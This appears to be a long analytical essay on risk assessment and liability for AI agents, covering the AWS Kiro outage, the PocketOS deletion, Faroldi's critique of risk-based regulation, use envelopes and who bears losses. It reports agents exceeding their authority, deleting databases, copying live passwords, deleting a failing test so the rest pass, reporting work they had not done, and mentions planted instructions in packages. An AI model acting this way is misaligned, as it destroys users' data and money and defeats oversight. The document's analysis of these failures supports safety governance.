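Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. According to its statement in The Stack, the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The argument has some merit, because a narrower role would probably have prevented the outage even if the agent chose its steps badly, and companies have long known how to restrict access.

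However, permissions determine how much damage an agent can do, and the agent still chooses which step to take. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake, but points out that here the agent did. An engineer with the same access would have had to decide that deleting a working system was a good way to repair it. Some engineers might, but nobody can say whether agents do so more often without figures for both engineers and agents.

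The mistake with permissions was also predictable. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use. Engineers under pressure to use a tool will often run it with whatever access they already have, and a provider should expect users to grant too much access. Under ISO 12100, foreseeable misuse remains the designer's concern. ISO 21448 goes further and counts user confusion caused by a poor interface as a fault or weakness of the system, so a provider cannot blame the user for a misleading permissions page.

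Amazon's response fits this view better than its statement does. It introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which does not depend on each engineer noticing that a role is too broad. The change shows that a workable safeguard was available before the outage, though it is not an admission that Kiro was at fault, since Amazon says it reviews every incident this way.

A fair test of a "user error" defence is whether the harm would still have happened if the user had followed all the information supplied. If it would have, the defence fails. It would probably fail for PocketOS, because Railway gave Crane no warning when he created the token. The defence is stronger for the Kiro outage if Amazon had told its engineers to use a narrower role, but Amazon did not say in its statement that it had. Even then, the error would explain only why the agent was able to delete the system.

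Companies can also avoid the question by blaming the agent. Cooper called the PocketOS agent a "rogue customer AI". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, objects to treating these tools as if they were people. Ferguson said in September that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, records later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa notes that the PocketOS case does not quite fit that pattern, because the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. Whichever company should pay for the result, Cursor could have enforced those rules in software and Railway could have limited that access.

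## Whether an open-ended agent can have defined limits

Cursor or Railway would have had to decide beforehand what the agent that deleted PocketOS's database should be able to do in order to restrict it. Machine designers make this decision in the first step of a risk assessment under ISO 12100, when they write down the machine's limits, and all the later steps depend on it. An agent that accepts any task a user can type may have no such limits. If so, its provider cannot complete even that first step and has no firm basis for telling intended use from misuse.

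### Faroldi's argument

Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that general agents are in exactly this position. Federico Faroldi directs a research centre on reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia. The argument has four premises:

1. Product-style risk assessment, in ISO's standards and in Article 9 of the AI Act, needs a stable intended purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and probabilities and severities that somebody can estimate.
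2. A general agent has no stable purpose, because its value lies in doing whatever the user needs.
3. Its possible misuses have no bound, because it can chain actions in sequences that no developer anticipated.
4. Nobody can settle the probabilities in advance, because the agent learns, plans and changes the surroundings in which harm occurs.

If all four are true, this kind of assessment cannot work for general agents. Faroldi doubts that better data or more careful testing would help, since the failures follow from "what it is to be a sufficiently general agent".

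"Helping users" is too broad a statement of an agent's purpose to identify any particular risk, but anything narrower misdescribes the product. Misuse is also hard to foresee. Faroldi compares a coffee machine, which people can misuse in a few ways that a designer could list, with a coding agent, which can do nearly anything a computer can. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk have the same problem, because they still require the provider to foresee harmful effects.

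The first premise requires more of risk assessment than engineers do. The designer of a spindle moulder rates the probability of a hazardous event as low, medium or high, and ISO accepts in its guidance that another team might choose a different rating. ISO asks designers to identify only readily predictable misuse, which is far from all possible misuse. For example, they do not have to foresee someone winding a rope round the spindle to haul in a trailer. The intended use can also include a dozen different jobs.

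A narrower version of the argument still holds despite this objection. An assessor needs some boundary that keeps the remaining uncertainty manageable, and a machine's physical form already provides much of it. A moulder in a workshop cannot empty a bank account in another city, but an agent with a browser and a password might, so the agent's provider has to create the boundary deliberately.

### Faroldi's two remedies

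Faroldi would keep risk assessment for agents in confined settings, such as a coding agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol. But Faroldi would change the assessment to treat risk as a property of the agent and its environment together, and gives two ways to calculate it.

One is the expected gap between what the agent does and what an ideally aligned agent would do in the same setting. If J is the expected value of a course of action, the risk is J(ideal) − J(actual). The other adds up the probabilities that the agent will break each of a set of constraints, such as "use only permitted actions" or "do not deceive". In practice an assessor would also want to score how serious each breach is, which gives:

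risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Here p is the probability of breaking a constraint in one run and s is the seriousness score. As an invented example, suppose an agent reads a forbidden password file in 2 runs out of 1,000, with a score of 1, and deletes an unrelated file in 1 run out of 1,000, with a score of 10. The risk per run is 0.002 + 0.010 = 0.012. Deleting the file contributes five times as much to this risk as reading the password file, although it happens half as often.

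The gap measure is harder to use, because somebody has to know what ideal behaviour would be. Faroldi stated this condition explicitly in an earlier abstract, printed in Zhang, Pengelly and colleagues' *Agentic AI* (2025). For many tasks, nobody can meet it. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) gives the example of allocating housing assistance, where speed, fairness and fraud prevention conflict and no single answer is correct. People can agree much more easily that an agent should not delete the applicants' files.

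Constraints also make it possible to score a run before any harm has occurred. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of long agent runs, sorts breaches into five kinds:

- **Goal:** the agent goes beyond what the user authorised.
- **Capability:** its tools or permissions do not support what it is trying to do.
- **Factual:** it acts on a belief that the evidence does not support.
- **Procedural:** it skips a check or confirmation before a serious step.
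- **State:** it loses track of what has happened, for example by carrying on after a tool reports failure.

The benchmark classifies each error by the constraint the agent broke, regardless of the consequence. An unauthorised email is a goal breach even if the harm is a loss of privacy. A provider can therefore find and correct an agent's habit of breaking a constraint, even in runs where it happened to harm nobody.

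For general agents, Faroldi proposes rules addressed to the agent itself. Human societies control people by imposing duties on those who can understand them, treat them as reasons and answer for breaking them, not by listing people's intended purposes and foreseeable misuses. Faroldi thinks a suitably designed agent could respond to reasons in this way, and cites proposals for "law-following AI", which would treat legal rules as reasons for action rather than as disadvantages to weigh against gains.

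Faroldi argues that such rules are necessary partly because observers cannot reliably distinguish an agent that accepts a rule from one that merely complies for now. This is also a problem for the remedy, because a provider could train an agent to accept the law and still be unable to show, before selling it, that the training had worked. Societies also do not rely on rules alone. A bank, for example, expects its clerks to be honest but also limits the payments each can approve.

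Faroldi sees the remedies as complementary and wants the EU's AI Office to commission a study of whether providers can meaningfully apply Article 9 to agents already on the market. The first remedy's practical value depends on how many useful agents a provider can confine tightly enough for it.

### Limiting actions and access instead of purposes

A provider can limit what an agent is able to do without settling what it is for. Nannini and colleagues hold that a provider's basic task is an exhaustive inventory of four things:

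- the external actions the agent can perform, such as sending email or changing a database;
- the data it reads and produces;
- the systems it connects to;
- the people whose rights it can affect.

The purpose of the inventory is to find out which laws apply to an agent, since an agent that books travel and one that repairs code fall under different rules even if they run on the same model. The inventory is also a good first draft of the agent's limits, because the provider can remove most of the entries. An agent that summarises email needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. If its connection to the mail system allows only reading, neither a mistake nor a hidden instruction can make it delete a message through that connection.

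*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, finds that general-purpose tools for acting in unrestricted environments expand what an agent can do the most, while tools that perform one narrow action expand it only somewhat. Replacing a general tool, such as a command line, with three specific tools is therefore a design measure in ISO's sense, even though the agent's stated purpose stays the same.

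Assessors can also base risk ratings on what an agent can access. The framework in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses a particular agent's access to rate each risk by impact, likelihood and relevance. In one example risk register, the risk that an agent gains unauthorised privileges scores 1 out of 5 for both impact and likelihood, because the agent has no access to restricted files. The assessor could give these scores without predicting what users would ask for.

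Taking this approach means accepting most of what Faroldi says about unforeseeable sequences. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with k tools that takes n steps has up to kⁿ possible paths. With ten tools and twenty steps, that is 10²⁰ paths, too many for any provider to test. But a provider can rule out an outcome without knowing every path. For example, if no tool or credential gives access to the production database, none of the paths can end with its deletion.

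Limits can also make the unknown probabilities in Faroldi's fourth premise matter less. If an agent's payment card has a €100 limit, the agent cannot spend more than €100 with the card, however likely the agent is to choose badly.

### Operating conditions in automated driving

Carmakers have already had to assess a product that moves through an open world. They do this by setting an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering body SAE, defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day. For example, a carmaker might approve a system only for motorways in dry daylight.

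The domain does not list everything that can happen on a motorway. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and that conventional testing has the same difficulty. It requires the tests to cover all the essential scenarios within the domain. An open set of situations therefore does not prevent assessment in a field that regulators take seriously. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules emphasised defining the domain and also required manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

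According to guidance from the University of York, a manufacturer that has defined a vehicle's operating conditions in writing must also demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a driver. If the manufacturer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, it may have to narrow them further.

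*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extended the idea to AI in general three years before Faroldi's paper. Khlaaf agrees that the risks of a general model are "intractable" to evaluate when nobody has defined where it will operate, but concludes that developers should define this and assess each intended use separately. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no authority certifies a "generic" vehicle for every kind of transport. Khlaaf's scheme describes an AI system's domain by its application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake.

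More recent work applies the method directly to agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) includes permission as well as physical ability in the domain. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy forbids it. Once the system operates outside its domain, every guarantee that depended on it no longer holds.

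The comparison with cars is weaker in two respects. A car can usually stop at the roadside, but Gardhouse and Oueslati note that an agent's orders and transactions may be impossible to undo and that it may have no clearly defined safe state to return to. A car can also measure rain or recognise a motorway, whereas the boundary between two office tasks may depend on the meaning of a sentence. Ordinary software can check whether an agent holds a key to a database more easily than it can check whether "tidy up the supplier list" includes removing a supplier.

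Even in driving, an operational design domain places little limit on the most automated cars. ISO 34503, the *Road Vehicles* standard for specifying these domains, applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, at which the car drives itself only under certain conditions. A level 5 car can drive anywhere, and its domain is "unlimited". The nearest equivalent to a level 5 car among agents is a general personal assistant.

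### What access limits cannot prevent

A sequence of permitted steps can cause harm. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to move an old database to a new format. All four opened a settings file and copied live production passwords from it into files they left behind. Reading settings and writing files are ordinary parts of such a job, so a list of forbidden actions would probably have missed the combination. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold.

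One response is to limit which capabilities an agent can combine. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority has adopted a rule of thumb that an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects people. The rule is cruder than a full analysis of action sequences, but a provider can apply it before release without having to predict them. It would not have stopped the coding agents from copying the passwords, because nothing in that task required untrusted input.

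Access limits also do little to prevent harm that depends on a task's purpose. An agent needs the same permissions to rank job applicants unfairly as to summarise meeting notes, since both tasks require only reading documents and writing text. Restrictions on deleting, sending or paying therefore cannot block the first task while allowing the second. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, the provider needs to limit tasks as well as access. Nannini and colleagues similarly say that if the provider of a general-purpose platform cannot predict what customers will do, it can exclude the sensitive uses in its contracts and software, or design for the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger.

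The limits must also stay fixed after the assessment. Some agents can find and connect to new tools while they work, so Nannini and colleagues say that an assessment records a set of tools that may already be out of date. An agent's stored memory can also change its behaviour over time. Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of the tools, memory and rules, and comparing the agent's behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavioural drift nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Their position on agents that nobody can confine or monitor is therefore close to Faroldi's.

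### A use envelope for "fix the failing tests"

A use envelope is the written record of the limits within which a provider has assessed an agent's risks. It covers the agent's tasks and users, the systems it may access, its permissions, and how long it may run. Writing one for a real request is a fair way to test whether an open-ended agent can have defined limits.

Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. When some fail, a programmer may tell a coding agent to "fix the failing tests" and leave it to find the cause. This task is open-ended because the fault could be in one line or in twenty files, or the tests themselves could be wrong.

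ISO's three kinds of machine limits translate fairly directly. The figures in the table are invented.

| Limit in ISO 12100 | Equivalent for an agent | Envelope for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Tasks and users | Repair code in one named project until its existing tests pass. The user is a programmer who can review the result. Changing tests, releasing software and altering live data are excluded |
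| Space | Systems and credentials | A disposable copy of the project, a test database with made-up records and a list of approved download sites. The agent may propose changes but not merge them. It has no production credentials |
| Time | Duration and spending | One hour and €20 of computing per task. Credentials expire when the task ends. A new model or tool requires a new assessment |

The other people this agent can affect include colleagues who work on the same code and customers whose records the finished program will handle.

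Products already offer many of the necessary controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that let users approve individual directories, code repositories or network addresses. These controls vary in strength, and a block inside the agent's own application is the easiest to bypass, because a bug or a planted instruction can defeat it. The provider should therefore keep production credentials out of the workspace, so that protecting them doesn't depend on the agent choosing not to use them.

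The York conditions help to complete the definition of the agent's operating limits. If a test fails because the agent lacks a password, the agent has reached the limit of its domain and should report the problem and stop. A credential mismatch also preceded the PocketOS deletion. This agent does have a safe state, because the user can discard the copy and lose only an hour's work.

We can check whether the classes still work by applying them to nine events that could follow from the request. For each event, the table lists a design measure, a safeguard and information for the user, in ISO's order of preference.

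| Event | Class | Design | Safeguard | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects a calculation and the tests pass | Intended use | Work on a disposable copy | Run every test again before anyone can merge the change | List the changed files |
| The agent deletes a failing test so that the rest pass | Failure in intended use | Make test files read-only | Require separate approval for any change to a test | State that passing tests do not prove a repair |
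| The agent finds an old production key and tries to delete a database | Failure in intended use | Give the workspace no route to production | Block deletions outside the copy | Explain how to remove old keys from a project |
| The agent copies a password from a settings file into code meant for publication | Failure in intended use | Supply only test passwords | Scan proposed changes for passwords | Warn users whose project is public |
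| The programmer connects the live database because the test data are out of date | Foreseeable misuse | Make the test data easy to refresh | Let only an administrator open the connection | Explain the danger beside the setting |
| The programmer uses a script to restart the agent each time it reaches its limit | Foreseeable misuse | Count time and spending across restarts | Pause after the third restart | Show the running total |
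| The programmer accepts every change unread | Foreseeable misuse | Keep changes small and reversible | Require a second reviewer for login and payment code | Show the riskiest changes first |
| The user asks the agent to hide a back door in the program | Abuse | Train the model to refuse | Detect repeated attempts and close the account | Publish the prohibition |
| An outsider plants instructions in a software package that the agent reads | Intended use by the programmer, abuse by the outsider | Allow connections only to approved addresses | Check downloads for planted instructions | Report what the software blocked |

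The CEN and CENELEC scheme would not normally require the measures in the back-door row, but they are reasonable for a provider that can refuse the request.

The table is incomplete, as any longer version would be. That matters less than Faroldi's argument suggests, because the design measures do not depend on a complete list. Keeping production systems out of the agent's reach guards against both the agent that finds an old key and the programmer who connects the live database. It would also guard against many events nobody has thought of, provided they involve production systems.

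The deleted test is the most awkward case. Deleting it breaks no access limit unless the provider has protected the test files, and the agent can truthfully report that no test fails any more. Making the tests read-only prevents this, but the agent then cannot finish when the test itself is wrong. It has to stop and ask, which is probably the right outcome but makes the agent slightly less useful. A provider would think of this protection only if it had considered what "fix" means in this task.

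### How often a loss would occur

Some arithmetic shows how much the choice of measure matters. All the figures in the example are invented. Suppose users run the coding agent 50,000 times a month, the agent attempts a deletion outside its task in 1 run out of 10,000, and 20% of accounts give it credentials that reach production. The expected number of losses is:

50,000 × 1/10,000 × 20% = 1 a month

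The provider considers either restricting credentials so that only 1% of accounts can reach production, or adding a confirmation prompt that leads users to stop one attempt in ten.

| Measure | Calculation | Expected losses a month | Expected losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 attempts × 20% | 1 | 12 |
| Confirmation prompt | 5 × 20% × 90% | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Restricted credentials | 5 × 1% | 0.05 | 0.6 |
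| Both | 5 × 1% × 90% | 0.045 | 0.54 |

Restricting credentials reduces expected losses from one a month to one every twenty months. The prompt would have to stop 95% of attempts to do as well. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did only slightly better than one in ten, so the invented figure is not especially harsh.

The calculation also bears on Faroldi's premise about probabilities, because a provider can choose between these measures without knowing whether the agent attempts such a deletion once in 10,000 runs or once in 1,000. At the higher rate, the monthly losses become 10 with no measure, 9 with the prompt and 0.5 with restricted credentials. At either rate, the prompt leaves eighteen times as many losses as restricted credentials do, because the rate multiplies every row equally.

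The provider cannot decide in the same way whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how often the agent attempts a deletion. Even if it saw no attempts in testing, the provider would need about 30,000 independent runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000. The tests would also have to resemble ordinary use, and the provider would have to run a new set for each new model.

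The example also assumes that every account uses the agent equally, which could easily be wrong. Firms that give an agent access to production may also use it most. If the 20% of accounts with access made half of all runs, the expected losses would be 2.5 a month. If the 1% left after the restriction made a tenth of all runs, the expected losses would be 0.5, ten times the figure in the table. Restricting credentials would still be the much better measure, but the provider should count runs as well as accounts.

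### What tests of coding agents found

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four coding agents exceeded their authority on harmless tasks that they could have finished without doing so. The study used 500 scenarios, six models and about 7,500 runs. One task was to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three of the four agents deleted another file, which held the only copy of the production credentials.

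The researchers also compared pairs of requests that differed only in whether they included a statement of what the user permitted. Claude Code exceeded its authority in none of the paired scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% of them without it. This gives some support to rules addressed to the agent, at least when they take the form of a clear written scope, and a provider could add such a statement to every task automatically. But Qu and colleagues suspect that an agent given the statement stops working out the boundaries and just matches its actions to the text. Users also rarely list everything that is off limits.

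The software around the model also had a large effect. Three products with permissive settings exceeded their authority in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The range for OpenHands, which asked before continuing, was 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate varied from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products. Limits in the surrounding software therefore seem able to greatly reduce how often agents exceed their authority, without any change to the model.

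The later *SNARE* study, by the same seven researchers, found that agents went too far in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The rate was highest, at 57.2%, for OpenHands with the model GLM-5. The researchers had steered the tests towards scenarios that produced failures and had broadened the definition of failure, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, a provider should not assume that a product that did well in one set of tests will stay within its limits in another.

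None of these percentages can replace the invented 1 in 10,000, because the tasks in both studies contained deliberate traps and many of the breaches were much less serious than deleting a production database. The studies do confirm that agents exceed their authority on ordinary requests often enough for a provider to measure it, and Faroldi's remedy for confined agents requires that measurement.

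### A general personal assistant

Suppose a provider tries to define an envelope for an assistant it advertises with the words "Leave your day to me". The assistant reads and answers email, manages the calendar, books travel, shops and handles documents.

The limits for a general-purpose assistant quickly become very wide. The user can be anyone, and the tasks are whatever the user wants done. The systems include the user's inbox, files, calendar and payment card, as well as any website. The people affected include everyone who writes to the user. The assistant works indefinitely and remembers what it learns. An assessor who reads these limits learns little more than that the assistant is for general use.

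An envelope is informative if it excludes something that the agent could do and that a user might plausibly ask for. The coding agent's envelope does this because it excludes releasing software and repairing live data, which programmers do ask agents to do. An envelope of "whatever the user wants done" excludes no such request, so almost nothing a user asks for can count as misuse, and most of the foreseeable misuse in the coding table would have no equivalent.

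Suppose, again with invented figures, that people give the assistant 50,000 tasks a month and it tries to send a confidential document to the wrong person in 1 task out of 10,000. Every account can send email, because answering email is part of the job, so the expected number of losses is five a month. A prompt that stops one attempt in ten would reduce this to 4.5. Restricting sending to 1% of accounts would reduce it to 0.05 but would take away a main function from the other 99%. This kind of restriction worked best for the coding agent, but it is the least practical option for the assistant's provider.

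Without human oversight, the assistant also fails the Spanish authority's rule of thumb because it combines all three conditions. It reads messages from strangers, has access to private documents and acts on the user's behalf. Frequent confirmation would formally meet the rule, but people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

Some limits are still informative. The provider can cap spending at €200 a week, delay outgoing messages for ten minutes, keep deleted files for a month, and require approval for any message to more than twenty people. These measures limit how bad or permanent a loss can be, whatever the user has asked for. They protect money and files better than confidential information, which nobody can make secret again once a stranger has read it.

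The provider could also divide the assistant into functions and assess each one separately, as Khlaaf recommends. A mode that only summarises email needs no permission to send it, and a travel mode needs a payment card with a spending limit but no access to medical letters. The difficulty is that information can pass between functions, and five functions make ten pairs. Users want a general assistant because it can combine functions, for example to read an invitation, check the calendar and book the train. If the provider closes the connections, the user has five narrow agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that locking down an agent's scope makes it easier to control but much less general, a trade-off that suits jobs such as processing claims or answering customers from a product catalogue.

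Faroldi's argument is therefore strongest against the assistant and much weaker against the coding agent. Both accept open-ended tasks, but only with the coding agent can the provider remove dangerous access without removing the product's main use. A provider that refuses to narrow the assistant can still limit the size of some losses. But it can rarely blame a loss on misuse, because the user will nearly always have asked for something the assistant was sold to do.

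## Who should bear the loss from a delegated task

The classes of use determine which risks a provider has to assess before it sells an agent, but not who pays when something goes wrong. A provider could assess every risk properly and still leave its customers to bear any losses.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a case from the *New York Times* in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The agent had chosen the sponsorship as a way to reach the goal Heyneman had set.

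### The argument from advertised delegation

The case for making the provider pay has four premises:

1. The provider invited users to hand over the task.
2. Handing over a task means not checking every step.
3. The provider can foresee the risk and reduce it for all its users at once.
4. Whoever invites people to stop checking, and can reduce the risk this creates, should bear the resulting losses.

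If all four hold, the provider should bear the losses that occur within the advertised use.

Every seller invites people to use its product, and a ladder maker does not pay for every fall. But an advertisement for an agent that says "Hand over any job" also invites people to take less care. The seller could reply that the user still chose the task. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, gives the end user "final responsibility" for using the chain of services at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a similar principle from the law on people who act for others, under which anyone who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice.

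Yao prefers a comparison with independent contractors. A customer who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the methods a contractor picks. The comparison fits an open-ended task better, because the user leaves the steps to the agent. But a human contractor can pay for the damage, whereas an AI agent "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. Someone else has to bear the contractor's share of the loss, and the natural candidate is the company that built and sold the agent. The user remains responsible for the goal, so if Heyneman had asked for a sponsorship and regretted it, he would have borne the loss.

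In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she had to approve each one, she would lose the time she hoped to save. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) likewise accepts that users could in theory avoid damage by verifying every output, but says this would make the agent much less useful.

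Users may also be unable to catch the failures that matter most. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, with 14 to 17 people rating each. They expected the failures they judged more severe to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These ratings are opinions, and nearly half the participants were software engineers. The researchers also collected 6,623 accounts of failures from Reddit. About a tenth concerned agents that reported work they had not done, so reading an agent's summary is a poor substitute for checking its steps.

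However, a user who does not check every step can still take care beforehand. Baum and colleagues argue that before the agent starts, people can set rules, limits and conditions under which it must check with them, and that they can review the results later. Because they had that earlier opportunity, they remain morally answerable for the outcome even if they did nothing wrong. This is a better argument for the user's responsibility than their choice of task alone, but it does not settle who pays, since someone can owe an explanation without owing money. Moreover, users can set only the limits that the product offers, and, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out, it is impractical to write a task description that anticipates every situation.

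*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find that developers can avoid harm at the lowest cost. The operator has less influence over the risk when the system is more autonomous or when the developer knows more than the operator.

The provider knows only part of what determines the risk. It may know how often its agent deletes the wrong folder, but only the user knows whether the folder holds duplicate photographs or a firm's only set of accounts. A user who gives an agent access to files they know are irreplaceable has taken a risk that the provider could not see.

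The argument therefore supports a narrower rule, that when an agent is used as advertised, the provider should bear losses caused by how the agent chose to do the task, except for any part the user could have avoided by taking an easy precaution they knew they needed. Keeping a backup is such a precaution, because it does not require anyone to watch the agent.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

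Economists usually ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *AI and the law* (2024) explains that if this party is liable, society gets a given amount of protection for the least money.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent destroys data worth €100,000 in 1 task out of 10,000. The expected loss is:

€100,000 × 1/10,000 = €10 a task

Suppose also that any one of three measures would prevent the whole loss.

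| Measure | Who pays for it | Cost per task | Expected loss avoided, minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising every step | User | €15 | −€5 |
| Restricted credentials | Provider | €0.50 | €9.50 |
| Separate backup | User | €0.20 | €9.80 |

Supervision costs more than the loss it prevents, so it is sensible for a user not to supervise, and a provider should not be able to blame the loss on that choice. A backup is the cheapest precaution, which suggests that the user should bear the loss. But this holds only if the user knows that no backup exists. Some users will believe they have one, for example because a settings page shows "backups on" even though the service stores the copies in the same place as the originals.

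| Who knows the backup is missing | Cost per task if the user bears the loss | Cost per task if the provider bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | €0.20: the user makes a backup | €0.50: the provider restricts credentials |
| Only the user | €0.20: the user makes a backup | €0.50: the provider restricts credentials |
| Only the provider | €10: nobody acts | €0.50: the provider restricts credentials |

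If nobody can establish what the user knew, the provider should bear the loss. Making the provider pay when the user knew wastes €0.30 a task, while making the user pay when only the provider knew wastes €9.50.

The provider could instead warn users that the backup is missing. Making one costs €0.20 a task, but a user who ignores the warning still faces an expected loss of €10. If more than about 3% of users ignore the warning, restricting everyone's credentials is cheaper. This matches ISO's preference for design measures over warnings.

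The same calculation applies to users who know they have no backup, because some will put off making one even if they would bear the loss. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards rewriting their instructions or checking more of the work. A provider should therefore restrict credentials even when the user would bear part of the loss.

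A backup can't recover lost money. In the Davos case, the easiest way to prevent the loss was probably a spending limit or a confirmation before any large commitment, and the provider has to build both.

### Careless users and dearer agents

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) warns that strict liability, or liability without fault, removes the victim's reason to take care. If providers compensated customers for every lost file, fewer people would make backups, and careful customers would pay for careless ones through higher prices. Herbosch also gives the example of someone who replaces their lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings, a case in which it would be wrong to make only the developer pay. Herbosch proposes reducing what a careless deployer can recover and expecting more care from deployers who have better information.

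Making providers liable would also raise prices, though perhaps not by much. In the invented example, a provider that bears the loss will spend €0.50 a task to avoid paying out €10, so the price should rise by about €0.50. The increase would be larger for an agent that is expensive for anyone to restrict.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that creators or operators who bear full liability will keep agents under tight control, which limits what the agents can do. Such limits are sometimes desirable. Heyneman, for example, would probably have welcomed an agent that could not sign a five-figure contract without asking, even though it would have been less capable.

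The objection is more serious when an agent benefits people who do not pay for it. Herbosch's examples include safer roads and drug research, where liability for every harm could discourage developers from making something valuable. Insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the loss so that victims do not have to. An agent that books travel or organizes files produces few benefits of this kind, so the case for such support is weaker.

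Liability can also discourage companies from finding out what might go wrong. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan expects it to deter developers of the most advanced AI from investigating and disclosing new risks, and therefore wants regulation as well. Yao would let courts count missing or selective records against the company that controlled the logging. That would discourage companies from keeping no records, but it would give them little reason to look for dangers that have not yet harmed anyone.

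### The problem of many hands

An agent usually depends on several companies. One provides the model, another builds the agent around it, and a deployer uses it, often with tools from other suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this as a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. Companies further down the chain depend on what those above them disclose, and they often lack the technical means to monitor or override the agent. Tool suppliers may fall outside the AI Act's main roles.

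After the PocketOS deletion, each of the four companies involved could argue that another company's precaution would have prevented the loss. If each company had to pay only for losses it caused alone, none would pay anything.

Splitting the loss equally is not a good answer either. Suppose four companies share an expected loss of €10 a task, and one of them could prevent it for €3 a task. That company's share of the loss is only €2.50, so it saves money by doing nothing, even though prevention would cost less than a third of the total loss.

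A better rule would make one company compensate the user for the whole loss and let it recover the money from whichever company neglected the cheapest precaution. The agent provider is usually the best choice because it advertised the agent, selected the model and the tools, and is the easiest for the user to find. If the model behaved worse than its documentation indicated, the agent provider could recover the money from the model provider.

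*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks" for agents that pass work to other agents. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. Since an agent cannot pay, the company behind it would have to accept the liability in advance.

This rule has two weaknesses. First, a small agent provider may be unable to pay a large claim, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability especially for model developers, who are often richer. Second, the agent provider needs evidence to recover its losses from anyone else. Srinivasan (2026) criticises the assumption of a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and wants policymakers to require systems for tracing agents' actions before serious harm occurs.

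### People who never agreed to the delegation

In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. According to Yao, the agent's operator had given it broad freedom to contribute code and write blog posts, and had not read the post before it appeared.

The arguments for making a user pay do not apply to someone in the maintainer's position. He did not choose the task or grant the access, he gained nothing from it, and no backup would have protected him. Herbosch argues that making such people bear the loss achieves nothing, because they cannot change their behaviour to avoid it. They should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer.

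It would make sense to let the injured outsider recover the full amount from either company. The companies could then divide the cost between themselves, and if one were bankrupt, the other would bear the shortfall. A contract between them should not reduce the outsider's claim. A private user, unlike a company, should pay an outsider only if the user was careless or acted in bad faith.

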